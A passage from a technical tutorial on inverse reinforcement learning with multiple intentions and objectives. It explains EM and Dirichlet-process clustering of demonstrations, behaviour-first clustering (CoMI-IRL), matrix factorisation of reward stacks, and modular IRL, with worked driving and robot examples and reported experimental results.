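The matrix **R** has a row for each demonstrator, so filling it in requires knowing who made each trip. Often the log doesn't record this. Even when it does, one person can have different intentions on different days, driving gently to the shops on Sunday and rushing to a meeting on Monday. In either case, the learner has to sort the trajectories into groups that share an intention. Researchers call this problem multi-intention IRL.

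Sorting the trajectories and fitting the rewards together is safer than fitting a reward to each trajectory separately and then grouping the rewards that look alike. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) points out that a single trajectory may contain too little evidence to fit a reward reliably. Because of reward shaping, two drivers with the same preferences could also end up with rewards that look quite different, so it is safer to compare how well each reward predicts the choices in a trajectory.

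### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a statistical technique for data with missing labels. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) applied it to IRL, where the missing label is the intention behind each trajectory. The researcher fixes the number of groups, *K*, in advance. For each group *k*, the program first guesses the reward weights θ*ₖ* and a share ρ*ₖ*, the fraction of trajectories that belong to the group. It then alternates between two steps.

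The E step computes each group's responsibility for each trajectory, meaning the probability that the trajectory came from that group if the current guesses are right:

$$z_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(\zeta_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\,P(\zeta_i\mid\theta_j)},\qquad P(\zeta_i\mid\theta_k)=\prod_{(s,a)\in\zeta_i}\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)$$

Here π with subscript θ*ₖ* is the policy of someone who has that reward and usually, but not always, picks the better action. The M step then sets each share to the group's average responsibility and refits each reward, counting every trajectory in proportion to its responsibility:

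$$\rho_k\leftarrow\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_{ik},\qquad \theta_k\leftarrow\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_{ik}\log P(\zeta_i\mid\theta)$$

Suppose the log of a shared car is divided into weeks, and only one person drives in any given week. The program guesses two rewards, one that makes the city route 80% likely each morning and one that makes it 43% likely, with shares of 0.5 each. In one week the driver took the city route four times and the motorway once. The probability of that sequence is about 0.08 under the first reward and 0.02 under the second, so the responsibilities are

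$$\frac{0.5\times0.08}{0.5\times0.08+0.5\times0.02}=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.08+0.5\times0.02}=0.2$$

In the M step, this week counts as 0.8 of a week for the first group and 0.2 of a week for the second. If the only other week in the log has one city trip and four motorway trips, the first group's responsibility for it is 0.03. The groups' new shares are then 0.42 and 0.58. The refitted rewards make the city route 78% likely in the first group and 30% likely in the second, a wider gap than before. In the next round, the first group's responsibility for the first week rises to 0.91.

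Sorting works only if each trajectory contains enough choices to form a pattern, so it matters that each one here covers weeks. If each trajectory were a single morning's choice between the two routes, a log with equal numbers of city and motorway trips would be just as probable with one driver who picks at random as with two drivers, one who always takes the city route and one who always takes the motorway.

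Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. Five trajectories came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. Some of the second expert's routes happened to miss most of the puddles. After one round, EM gave one of these routes a 0.3 probability of coming from the puddle-avoider, a reasonable estimate for an ambiguous route. The researchers set *K* to 5, and the program returned two distinct policies and three copies.

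They then had a person drive a simulated car in four styles. The driver avoided both collisions and the verge in "safe", avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road in "student", hit every car but stayed on the road in "demolition", and hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road in "nasty". After sorting these recordings with *K* = 6, the program used Bayes' rule to work out which group a new stretch of "student" driving probably came from. The resulting policy did better than policies learned from the new recording alone or from all the recordings lumped together.

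When a new driver's group is uncertain, the program averages the groups' rewards, weighted by each group's probability, and plans for the average. If the driver is equally likely to be hurried or thrifty, the average ranks the country road first, as the single reward fitted to both groups did. Here the country road is a reasonable hedge, because either driver would lose only a little compared with their favourite route.

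EM can use almost any IRL method in its M step. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried seven in the driving experiment, and the two that maximise the probability of the data, including maximum-entropy IRL, worked best. *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition* (Feng, Jiang and Tang, 2024) replaced the weighted features with a neural network for each group, to separate a simulated radar's searching from its tracking.

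### Inferring the number of groups

Also in 2011, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* gave every demonstration its own reward instead of sorting demonstrations into groups, so it didn't need to determine how many groups there are. The model assumes that all the rewards come from one population distribution, which it also infers. If a short trip reveals little about its driver, the estimate moves closer to what is common in the population. In randomly generated decision problems with one 50-step demonstration per task, this model's policies improved as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies from a version with one shared reward slowly got worse. The approach suits commuters whose priorities vary smoothly, but it doesn't identify which trips belong together.

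Choi and Kim's model does form groups and infers how many there are. It uses a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over ways of dividing things into any number of groups. Before looking at what happens in a trajectory, the model assigns it to a group with these probabilities:

$$P(\text{existing group }k)=\frac{n_k}{N-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{N-1+\alpha}$$

Here *nₖ* is the number of other trajectories already in the group, *N* is the total number of trajectories, and α is a number the researcher chooses. Suppose there are ten trajectories, nine of them form groups of six and three, and α is 1. The tenth then has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting its own.

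To combine this prior with the evidence, the program repeatedly takes a trajectory, draws a candidate group from these probabilities, and compares how well the current and candidate groups' rewards explain the trajectory. If the candidate is a newly opened group, the program draws its reward at random from a prior over rewards. The trajectory always moves if the candidate's reward explains it better. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the candidate's likelihood divided by the current group's. For example, if the likelihoods are 0.08 and 0.02, the trajectory always accepts a proposed move to the better group and accepts a proposed move back a quarter of the time. If the two groups are equally large and no new one opens, it spends 80% of its time in the better group, which matches the responsibility that EM calculated. Between moves, the program slightly adjusts each group's reward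 in a direction that tends to make the group's trajectories more probable.

The prior discourages unnecessary groups. If 99 trajectories are already in one group and α is 1, the hundredth has a prior probability of only 1% of starting another. For the two options to be equally likely, the trajectory would have to be about 100 times more probable under a new reward, averaged over all the rewards the prior allows, than under the existing one. This guards against creating a group for every odd trip, but it also makes a rare driving style easy to miss. The researcher still influences the number of groups by choosing α. With α = 1, the expected number under the prior is about 2.9 for 10 trajectories, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, and a larger α raises all three.

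Choi and Kim compared their model with EM using three trajectories from each of three drivers on a simulated highway. They measured how much value a driver would lose by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the driver's own best policy.

| Method | Groups found | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | none | 0.52 |
| EM, *K* = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, *K* = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
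| Dirichlet process, two reward priors | 3.1 and 3.3 | 0.36 and 0.35 |

EM did worst when *K* was exactly right. A round of EM never makes the recorded trajectories less probable, but EM can settle in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. With three groups, it often merged two drivers and had no spare group to separate them. An unlucky start can cause this: if two groups begin with the same reward and equal shares, they get the same data with the same weights in every round and never separate.

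Random restarts help EM, but it can still group demonstrations wrongly. Choi and Kim also recorded three trajectories from each of four players of a *Mario Bros* game: an all-round expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a player who avoided both coins and enemies. With *K* = 4 and 100 restarts, EM used only three groups and mixed the coin collector's trajectories with those of the expert and the enemy killer. The Dirichlet-process model found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's between two groups. Both groups had a reward of 1.00 for killing an enemy, but the reward for collecting a coin was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. The enemy killer may have had two intentions, or the model may have estimated the coin reward of a single intention imprecisely.

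Later methods relax the assumption that rewards are weighted sums of hand-chosen features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines Dirichlet-process grouping with neural-network rewards, again without fixing the number of intentions in advance.

Researchers who use EM can instead try several values of *K* and compare how well each predicts trajectories left out of the fitting. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, did this with recordings of mice in a maze, using a version of EM that computes responsibilities for each step instead of each trajectory. Predictions improved with every increase in *K*, but the gains levelled off from *K* = 4. The team chose *K* = 3, partly because the maze had two obvious goals (water and the way home), which left exploration as the third.

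### Sorting by behaviour first

All of these methods group trajectories by the reward that best explains each one. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which instead groups trajectories that look alike and only then fits a reward to each group. Researchers can therefore inspect the groups before any reward learning begins, and can more easily tell whether a failure came from the grouping or the reward learning.

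CoMI-IRL has three stages:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns each trajectory into a vector, a list of 32 numbers that summarises its states and actions.
2. A clustering algorithm groups trajectories whose vectors point in similar directions.
3. An ordinary single-reward method, either adversarial IRL or generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), runs separately on each group.

The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it trains without labels. It processes each trajectory twice, randomly switching off some of its units each time, which gives two slightly different vectors *z* and *z′*. Training makes these two similar to each other and different from the vectors of other trajectories in the batch, by minimising

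$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(z,z')/\rho}}{\sum_{v\ne z}e^{\operatorname{sim}(z,v)/\rho}}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ρ controls how sharply the loss penalises similarity to the wrong vectors, and the sum covers every other vector in the batch, including *z′*. The encoder also learns to give short segments of a trajectory vectors close to that of the whole. This turned out to be essential for a simulated arm called Reacher, where the main clustering score fell from 0.83 to 0.46 without the segment terms.

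In the second stage, the program links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting network falls into separate pieces, those are the groups. Otherwise, an algorithm finds sets of trajectories with many strong links to each other and few to the rest. The number of groups depends on the algorithm's settings, but nobody has to specify it, because the program chooses the settings for which small changes alter the groups least.

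Mone and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. Reacher is a two-joint arm with six possible targets, and Pusher is an arm that pushes an object to one of six places. Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah each move forwards, move backwards or balance. The researchers trained a policy for every task and recorded 100 trajectories from each. By their count, the correct number of groups was therefore six for each arm and three for each of the other robots.

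The main competitor was Ess-InfoGAIL (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a method for unbalanced mixtures of demonstrations, a few of which are labelled. It trains one policy that takes a code specifying which behaviour to produce, and it learns what the codes mean while learning to imitate. The user has to choose the number of codes. In the comparison, Ess-InfoGAIL used labels for 1% of the demonstrations, while CoMI-IRL used none.

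Three scores measure the quality of the groups. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a trajectory's group reveals about its true source. If *U* is the true grouping, *V* the one found, *I* their mutual information and *H* the entropy of each, then a common version is

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(U;V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

It is 0 when the groups give no information about the sources and 1 when they match the sources exactly. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is based on pairs of trajectories. Let *a* be the number of pairs that both groupings put together, *e* the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and *m* the number of pairs that each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings. Then ARI = (*a* − *e*)/(*m* − *e*), which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. The silhouette score can be computed without true labels. For each trajectory,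 it takes the average distance to trajectories in the nearest other group, subtracts the average distance to the others in its own group, and divides by the larger of the two. The score is the average over all trajectories and ranges from −1 to 1.

The table gives NMI scores when the two competing methods had the correct number of groups. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, ran on the original trajectories without an encoder.

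| Robot | K-means | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

CoMI-IRL matched or beat the other methods on every robot without knowing the number of groups. Ess-InfoGAIL depended heavily on that number. On Hopper, its score fell from 1.00 with three codes to 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. But K-means also sorted the demonstrations perfectly on Pusher and Hopper, so those two tasks don't show that the encoder is useful. The silhouette scores are even less informative. On Pusher, K-means and CoMI-IRL both recovered the true groups exactly, yet their silhouette scores were 0.15 and 0.98. The difference must come from the space in which the researchers measured distances, since training had pulled CoMI-IRL's vectors into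 tight clusters.

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. It scored an NMI of 0.84 and an ARI of 0.63. Splitting six groups of 100 exactly in half would give 0.84 and 0.62, so the method apparently lost points only for splitting groups and hardly ever mixed trajectories from different targets. The extra groups would be useful to someone who wants to control the arm's posture, but they are a mistake if the goal is to group demonstrations by their true reward, which depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target.

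Mone and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance, which ignores differences of scale and shaping and is 0 for a perfect match. On Reacher, the reward learned for a single elbow position was 0.71 from the true reward, worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six codes. Taking the higher of the two elbow positions' rewards at each point reduced the distance to 0.54. Combining the rewards this way requires knowing which two groups share a target, and the researchers suggest studying such relations between groups in future work.

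On the other four robots, CoMI-IRL's best version came closer to the true rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, with a distance of 0.34 against 0.64 on Pusher, for example. Better sorting doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Hopper, the gain came from the choice of IRL method, since both methods sorted the demonstrations perfectly. CoMI-IRL's distance there was 0.56 with adversarial IRL and 0.72 with GAIL, compared with 0.70 for Ess-InfoGAIL. On Walker2d, K-means groups were much less accurate than CoMI-IRL's, but the rewards learned from them were about equally far from the truth (0.59 and 0.58).

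Good groups made a clearer difference to the policies on Reacher than on Walker2d. On Reacher, CoMI-IRL's policies beat Ess-InfoGAIL's by 2.4 to 4.7 standard deviations of the difference between paired runs. On Walker2d, the policies from the CoMI-IRL version with adversarial IRL beat Ess-InfoGAIL's by only 0.39 to 0.64 standard deviations.

Mone and colleagues also tried an earlier Bayesian method that infers the number of groups. It put nearly all the demonstrations into one group on Reacher, Pusher and Hopper. Full planning would have taken about 50 hours for each pass through the data, so they had replaced the method's planning step with simple local controllers. The failure shows that the method is hard to scale to continuous movement, but it is not a fair test of Dirichlet-process grouping in small problems like Choi and Kim's.

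Because each group has its own reward, CoMI-IRL can add behaviours later. The encoder trains further on old and new trajectories together, with a penalty for moving the old vectors. New trajectories that lie far from every existing group form new groups, and only these need new rewards. When the researchers held back some behaviours and added them afterwards, the method found the right number of groups for Pusher and the same twelve for Reacher, but too many for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

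### When similar behaviour and similar rewards come apart

Grouping by behaviour works well if each reward produces distinct behaviour. But two drivers may take the same motorway, one to save fuel and the other to avoid junctions. Their trajectories look the same, so CoMI-IRL would group them together and fit one reward to both. EM can't separate them either if they always make the same choices. If their choices differ at one junction in a long trip, however, EM can give that choice a lot of weight, while an encoder trained on overall similarity might give it little.

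Conversely, one reward can lead to different behaviour from different starting states. Suppose two commuters with the same priorities drive to the same office, one from the north and the other from the south. They share no roads, so grouping by behaviour would probably separate them. EM could keep them together because a single reward can explain both trips.

Separating them also loses evidence about the weights. The northern commuter's choices might set only an upper limit on the weight on time, and the southern commuter's only a lower limit, so it takes both to confine the weight to a range. Reacher's elbow positions are a mild version of this problem, and combining the two rewards helped for a similar reason.

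When demonstrations are grouped by reward, poor reward estimates produce poor groups, which in turn produce poor reward estimates. Grouping by reward also requires repeatedly working out how someone with each candidate reward would behave, which takes a lot of computation for a robot with continuous movements. CoMI-IRL avoids both problems but assumes that trajectories that look alike serve the same purpose. One could use behaviour to form many small groups and then merge any that a single reward explains equally well. This would have paired up Reacher's elbow positions, but Mone and colleagues did not test it.

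With either order, the learner ends up with one combined reward per group rather than separate objectives. The group labels don't show whether two groups weigh the same objectives differently or have entirely different objectives. The group rewards can serve as the rows of **R**, but the learner still has to factor that matrix to find objectives shared across groups.

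## Splitting learned rewards into shared objectives and personal weights

Once the learner has a combined reward for each demonstrator or group, stacked as the rows of **R**, the next step is to find *k* shared objectives (the rows of **O**) and each demonstrator's weights (the rows of **W**) that make **WO** as close as possible to **R**. A mixing matrix can change the objectives and weights together without changing **WO**, so many pairs fit equally well, and every method has to rely on an assumption that the behaviour doesn't show.

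### Factoring the stack

The most direct approach comes from Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*: infer a reward for each demonstrator, stack the rewards and factor the stack. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is a general technique for approximating a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. Its most common form minimises the squared error:

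$$\min_{\mathbf W\ge0,\;\mathbf O\ge0}\;\|\mathbf R-\mathbf W\mathbf O\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\big(R_{ij}-(\mathbf W\mathbf O)_{ij}\big)^2$$

The standard algorithm, due to Lee and Seung, starts from positive guesses and alternates between two updates:

$$\mathbf O\leftarrow\mathbf O\circ\frac{\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf R}{\mathbf W^{\top}\mathbf W\mathbf O},\qquad \mathbf W\leftarrow\mathbf W\circ\frac{\mathbf R\,\mathbf O^{\top}}{\mathbf W\mathbf O\,\mathbf O^{\top}}$$

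The multiplication ∘ and the division work entry by entry. An entry grows if the current product is too small in the places that entry affects, and shrinks if the product is too large there. The updates keep every entry nonnegative and never increase the error.

The two drivers from before have rewards of (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) for three roads. With a single objective, the best approximation gives both drivers (2, 2, 2), which leaves a squared error of 4 out of a total squared reward of 28. Both drivers then appear indifferent between the roads, although each driver's favourite is the other's least favourite. Two objectives reduce the error to zero, so a third can't improve the fit.

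The right number of objectives is harder to see in real data, because extra objectives can fit the errors in the estimated rewards. As with the number of groups, a better test is how well the model predicts trips left out of the fitting. The squared error also counts every entry equally, even though a driver's estimated reward for a road they never go near is mostly guesswork.

The algorithm does not favour the true objectives over others that fit. Once **WO** equals **R**, every ratio in the updates is one and **W** and **O** stop changing, so the result depends on the starting guess. Requiring non-negativity helps less than it seems to, because learned rewards often include negative numbers, and the learner then has to add a constant before factoring. As the example of the two drivers showed, a larger constant allows objectives that are further apart.

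NMF also doesn't make each driver's weights sum to one, and dividing them by their total afterwards makes the answer depend on the units. If a driver has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and the first objective is rescaled to be twice as large, the weights become (0.25, 0.5), which is 33% and 67% after division. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2022) presents a method that estimates the weights and rewards together while keeping the weights within their constraints. On basic benchmark problems, they found that it estimated both more appropriately than earlier methods, which either took the objectives as known or ignored the constraints. The KAKEN record of Kishikawa's Japanese research grant, *Analysis of the latent preference mechanism that produces diverse behaviors*, describes the research as the world's first formulation of multi-objective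 IRL, though that depends on the definition, since researchers were already estimating weights on several known goals in 2013.

Requiring the weights to sum to one fixes the units if the demonstrators' weights vary enough, but objectives can still mix. A *k* × *k* mixing matrix has *k*² entries, and the requirement removes only *k* degrees of freedom, which leaves two free numbers for two objectives and twenty for five. The requirement also assumes that everyone's rewards are on the same scale. In the maximum-entropy model, a driver who picks the better road more reliably has larger rewards and might need weights that sum to more than one.

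### Assumptions that pick one answer

When weights are non-negative and sum to one, each demonstrator's reward is a weighted average of the objectives. With two objectives, the demonstrators' rewards lie on the line segment between them, and with three, they lie inside a triangle with an objective at each corner. The learner has to estimate the corners from the points inside.

For the two drivers, the objectives (2 + *t*, 2 − *t*, 2) and (2 − *t*, 2 + *t*, 2) fit perfectly for any *t* of at least 1, if rewards may be negative. Different assumptions choose different values of *t*:

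| Assumption | *t* | Objectives | First driver's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objective has a demonstrator who cares about nothing else | 1 | (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2) | 1, 0 |
| The objectives are as close together as possible | 1 | (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2) | 1, 0 |
| Weights contain as many zeros as possible | 1 | (3, 1, 2), (1, 3, 2) | 1, 0 |
| Objectives contain as many zeros as possible | 2 | (4, 0, 2), (0, 4, 2) | 0.75, 0.25 |
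| The drivers are known to lean 60:40 in opposite directions | 5 | (7, −3, 2), (−3, 7, 2) | 0.6, 0.4 |

In an experiment, it is easy to get a demonstrator who pursues a single objective, for example by asking someone to use as little fuel as possible. Ordinary traffic is unlikely to include such a driver for every objective, because hardly anyone ignores safety. If the most fuel-conscious driver gives safety 20% of the weight, the "fuel" objective learned from that driver will be one-fifth safety, and this mixture will not be detectable from the fit.

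Under the smallest-volume assumption, the objectives are the corners of the smallest triangle that contains all the demonstrators (or its equivalent in more dimensions). With two objectives, these corners are the two most extreme demonstrators. With three or more, the assumption can recover the true objectives even if every demonstrator cares about more than one. Suppose six drivers each give 80% of the weight to one of three objectives, 20% to another and none to the third, covering all six combinations. The smallest triangle around them has the true objectives at its corners. If the split is two-thirds to one-third instead, an upside-down triangle of the same size also contains all six drivers, so the assumption no longer determines which objectives are correct. It therefore works only if some demonstrators have fairly extreme weights, and in particular if some ignore at least one objective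 entirely.

Sparsity means having many zeros, either in the weights or in the objectives. Sparse weights make sense when there are many possible goals and each person pursues only a few. Sparse objectives make sense for rare events, such as collisions or deliveries, but not for fuel, since driving on any road uses some. Whether an objective is sparse also depends on which reward counts as zero. If we subtract 2 from all the rewards in the example, the objectives become (*t*, −*t*, 0) and (−*t*, *t*, 0), which have the same number of zeros whatever *t* is.

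If the weights are known, ordinary linear regression can find the objectives, as long as there are at least *k* demonstrators with linearly independent weights. The weights might come from instructions in an experiment or from a questionnaire. Errors in the weights cause errors in the objectives. For example, if drivers whose true weights are 60:40 report 65:35, the first objective comes out as about (5.3, −1.3, 2) instead of (7, −3, 2), even though the fit is still perfect.

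### Pushing demonstrators towards a common reward vector

When a method fits each person's reward first and factors the rewards afterwards, errors in the first step carry over to the second. *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both at once with Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ).

It builds on *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method that searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. A Q-function gives the long-run return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. For a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy, with the entropy coefficient set to one, subtracting the discounted value of what comes next recovers the reward:

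$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$$

In the bridge example, roads C and D lead from the bridge to the office and have rewards of 1 and 0. The bridge is therefore worth log(*e* + 1) ≈ 1.31. Road A leads to the bridge and has a Q-value of 3.31, so its reward is 3.31 − 1.31 = 2.

*IQ-Learn* proves that for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. Its method can therefore adjust Q directly, without training a discriminator or solving a new planning problem for each candidate reward. But the ambiguity from shaping remains. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out, the method doesn't identify a unique reward unless the researcher adds a normalisation.

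MOIQ infers a reward vector for each demonstrator, with one entry per objective, and penalises differences between the demonstrators' vectors. Yang and colleagues call the resulting agreement reward consensus. A squared penalty, for instance, would look like this, with **r**ᵢ as demonstrator *i*'s reward vector and β as the strength of the penalty:

$$\beta\sum_{i<j}\sum_{s,a}\big\|\mathbf r_i(s,a)-\mathbf r_j(s,a)\big\|^2$$

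Suppose two drivers have weights of (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and a road has a combined reward of 5 for the first driver and 4 for the second. The first driver's reward vector for that road could be (5, 5), (6, 3) or (7.5, 0), among others. The second's could be (4, 4), (6, 3) or (0, 6). Only (6, 3) matches the combined rewards of both drivers.

So the assumption that the learner knows the weights selects a factorisation here. Even then, the shared vector could include shaping. Requiring agreement may also be wrong. Two drivers who both want safety may have different ideas of what is safe, and a strong penalty on disagreement would produce a compromise that describes neither.

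Often the weights are unknown for some of the recordings. For these, MOIQ uses a neural network, called the posterior network, to predict the demonstrator's weights from the trajectory. Recordings with known weights guide its predictions, and without any of them the ambiguity about mixing would return.

Yang and colleagues found MOIQ competitive when the labels were few and noisy, and close to expert-level performance when every demonstration had a label. They also report that the shared reward transfers to preferences that none of the demonstrators had. How well it transfers should depend on how far the new preference is from theirs. If two demonstrators weight two objectives 55:45 and 45:55, the predicted reward for someone who cares only about the first objective is 5.5 times the first demonstrator's reward minus 4.5 times the second's, which multiplies any errors in those rewards by the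 same factors.

### Pooling evidence without naming objectives

For some uses, the shared objectives don't have to be the right ones. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) want to predict how each of many people would react to a change, such as the closure of a train line, when each person has visited only part of the network.

They factor the policies instead of the rewards. For each person, state and action, they take the logarithm of the action's probability relative to that of a reference action. They then model the resulting matrix as **WΦ**, where **Φ** contains *k* shared components and **W** says how much of each component a person has. The fit minimises

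$$-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_{i_t}(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mathbf\Phi\|_F^2$$

where the first term rewards making the recorded choices probable, and the other two keep the numbers small, which favours explanations with few components.

Suppose a driver has never been to a certain junction, and elsewhere behaves like an equal mixture of two drivers who have been there. If the log-odds of turning left there are 2 for one of them and −1 for the other, the model predicts 0.5 for the newcomer, or a 62% chance of turning left. This works only if the people who visit the junction have sufficiently varied mixtures of components. If they all have the same mixture, their choices don't show how someone with a different mixture would behave there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations at selected states from the demonstrators who revealed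 most about one component. Errors grew mainly in that component, and grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that component.

Large gaps in the data are also a problem for ordinary NMF. *Non-Negative Multiple Matrix Factorization* points out that very sparse data may not contain enough information for a good factorisation, and adds complementary data to help estimate the factors. For drivers, the complementary data might be questionnaire answers.

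Tran and colleagues compared their method with learning each demonstrator's reward separately and with sorting demonstrators into four groups. All the demonstrators were programs with known rewards, and each reward was a weighted sum of four features hidden from the learner. Highway is a driving simulator, FourRooms is a grid where agents collect coloured objects, and RecSim simulates people choosing recommended items and tiring of topics. The table gives the correlation between each demonstrator's learned and true rewards in states that only other demonstrators had visited. These results use 128 demonstrators and 500 decisions from each.

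| Environment | Shared components | Separate rewards | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| FourRooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Grouping did as well as shared components on Highway but much worse elsewhere, as one would expect when people differ in degree. In RecSim, the researchers also made each user's favourite topic appear less often, so the best behaviour led to unfamiliar states. Policies from separate rewards lost about 18 points of return, relative to the best possible policy, for every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states. The shared-component policies showed no clear loss.

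The components themselves are not objectives. Entries of **W** can be negative, and any rotation of the components fits equally well. Rotation changes neither each person's combined reward nor the overall size of **W** and **Φ**, which is all the penalties measure. The method can therefore predict behaviour without determining what the objectives are.

Even the number of components may not equal the number of objectives. Planning turns rewards into action probabilities non-linearly, so four objectives can need more than four components. When Tran and colleagues varied the number of components, *k*, choosing too few made the results gradually worse. In RecSim the results stopped improving at four components, matching the number of reward features, but on Highway and FourRooms they kept improving beyond four. The point where improvement stopped therefore matched the number of objectives in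 only one of the three environments.

The method is also faster: with 128 demonstrators on Highway, it ran about 13 times faster than fitting each one separately. Because a reward is nearly linear in the logarithm of the policy, the method can convert *k* components into rewards and mix the results, instead of doing the conversion for every person. This mixing is approximate. In 12 comparisons, the approximation and the exact calculation each did better five times, and two were too close to call.

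To get unique rewards, Tran and colleagues assume they know a certain average of each person's rewards over the actions in each state. In the experiments, that average was zero in every state, and they adjusted the true rewards to match before computing the correlations. The high correlations therefore don't show that real people's rewards satisfy the assumption. If the assumed average is wrong, it could spoil predictions for a changed environment, as shaping does.

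### Choosing the objectives in advance

The ambiguity about mixing disappears if the researcher says at the start what each objective is. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, did this for walking. A simulated person on a pavement had to follow the path, approach targets and avoid obstacles, and each of these was a module: a small decision problem with its own states and reward. The researchers solved each module once with a reward of 1, then assumed that the walker's overall Q-function is a weighted sum:

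$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{n}w_n\,Q_n(s_n,a),\qquad\sum_n w_n=1$$

The learner only has to infer the weights. With three modules of 121 states each, it handles 363 states instead of the about 1.8 million needed to represent every combination of the three.

The sum is accurate only if the modules hardly affect each other. A Q-function calculated for one module in isolation assumes that the walker will pursue only that module's goal from the next step on. When a target is to the left and the path goes right, the sum counts the full value of both, although the walker can't have both at once. Rothkopf and Ballard note that learning the modules' values from the walker's actual behaviour avoids this problem.

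They ran 100 simulations for each combination of weights in steps of 0.1. The typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.15 for almost every combination. The estimates remained accurate even when the walker's routes varied a great deal, as when a walker rewarded only for avoiding obstacles wandered all over the area. When the walker ignored targets or obstacles completely, errors stayed below 0.08, so including an unnecessary module did little harm. The estimates were clearly off when there were fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles along the way.

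Two details make these results harder to apply to people. First, Rothkopf and Ballard reduced the errors with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, meant to favour sparse ones, and they set its strength by checking against the true weights, which nobody has for a real walker. If weights are non-negative and sum to one, their absolute values also sum to one, so the penalty is the same whether or not they are sparse. It may have helped by discouraging negative weights. Second, their likelihood treats each module as if it chose the action separately. If a target adds one point for going left and an obstacle adds one point for going right, the summed values are equal and each direction should have a probability of 50%, but multiplying the modules' separate probabilities gives about 20% for each.

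*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) corrected the formula and applied modular IRL to 25 students walking through a virtual room. The students followed a path in all four conditions. They also had to avoid obstacles in one condition, collect targets in another, and do both in a third. Each module had its own reward *r* and discount factor γ, so an object at distance *d* was worth *r*γ*ᵈ*.

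The learned rewards carried over from one condition to another. Zhang and colleagues combined the rewards from the path-and-obstacles and path-and-targets conditions to predict the rewards for all three tasks together. After rescaling, the predictions were 0.177 for targets, 0.415 for obstacles and 0.408 for the path, and the direct estimates were 0.180, 0.422 and 0.398. These are averages over 25 people, so individual changes could have cancelled out, but they suggest that the modules describe something stable about walking. Rewards for objects that didn't matter to the current task were not stable.

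The evidence that the weights matter is weaker. With all three tasks, the full model's predicted direction was off by an average of 27.7°, against 51.1° for an IRL method without modules. A simpler version that gave every relevant module a reward of plus or minus 1, and estimated only the discount factors, was off by 29.8°. Most of the improvement came from dividing the task into modules, and little from learning how much each person valued them. One reason may be that a discount factor can partly substitute for a weight. A target with *r* = 1 and γ = 0.8 is worth 0.51 at a distance of 3, and so is one with *r* = 0.8 and γ = 0.86. The two differ at other distances, but each trial included only about 100 decisions, which may be too few to tell them apart.

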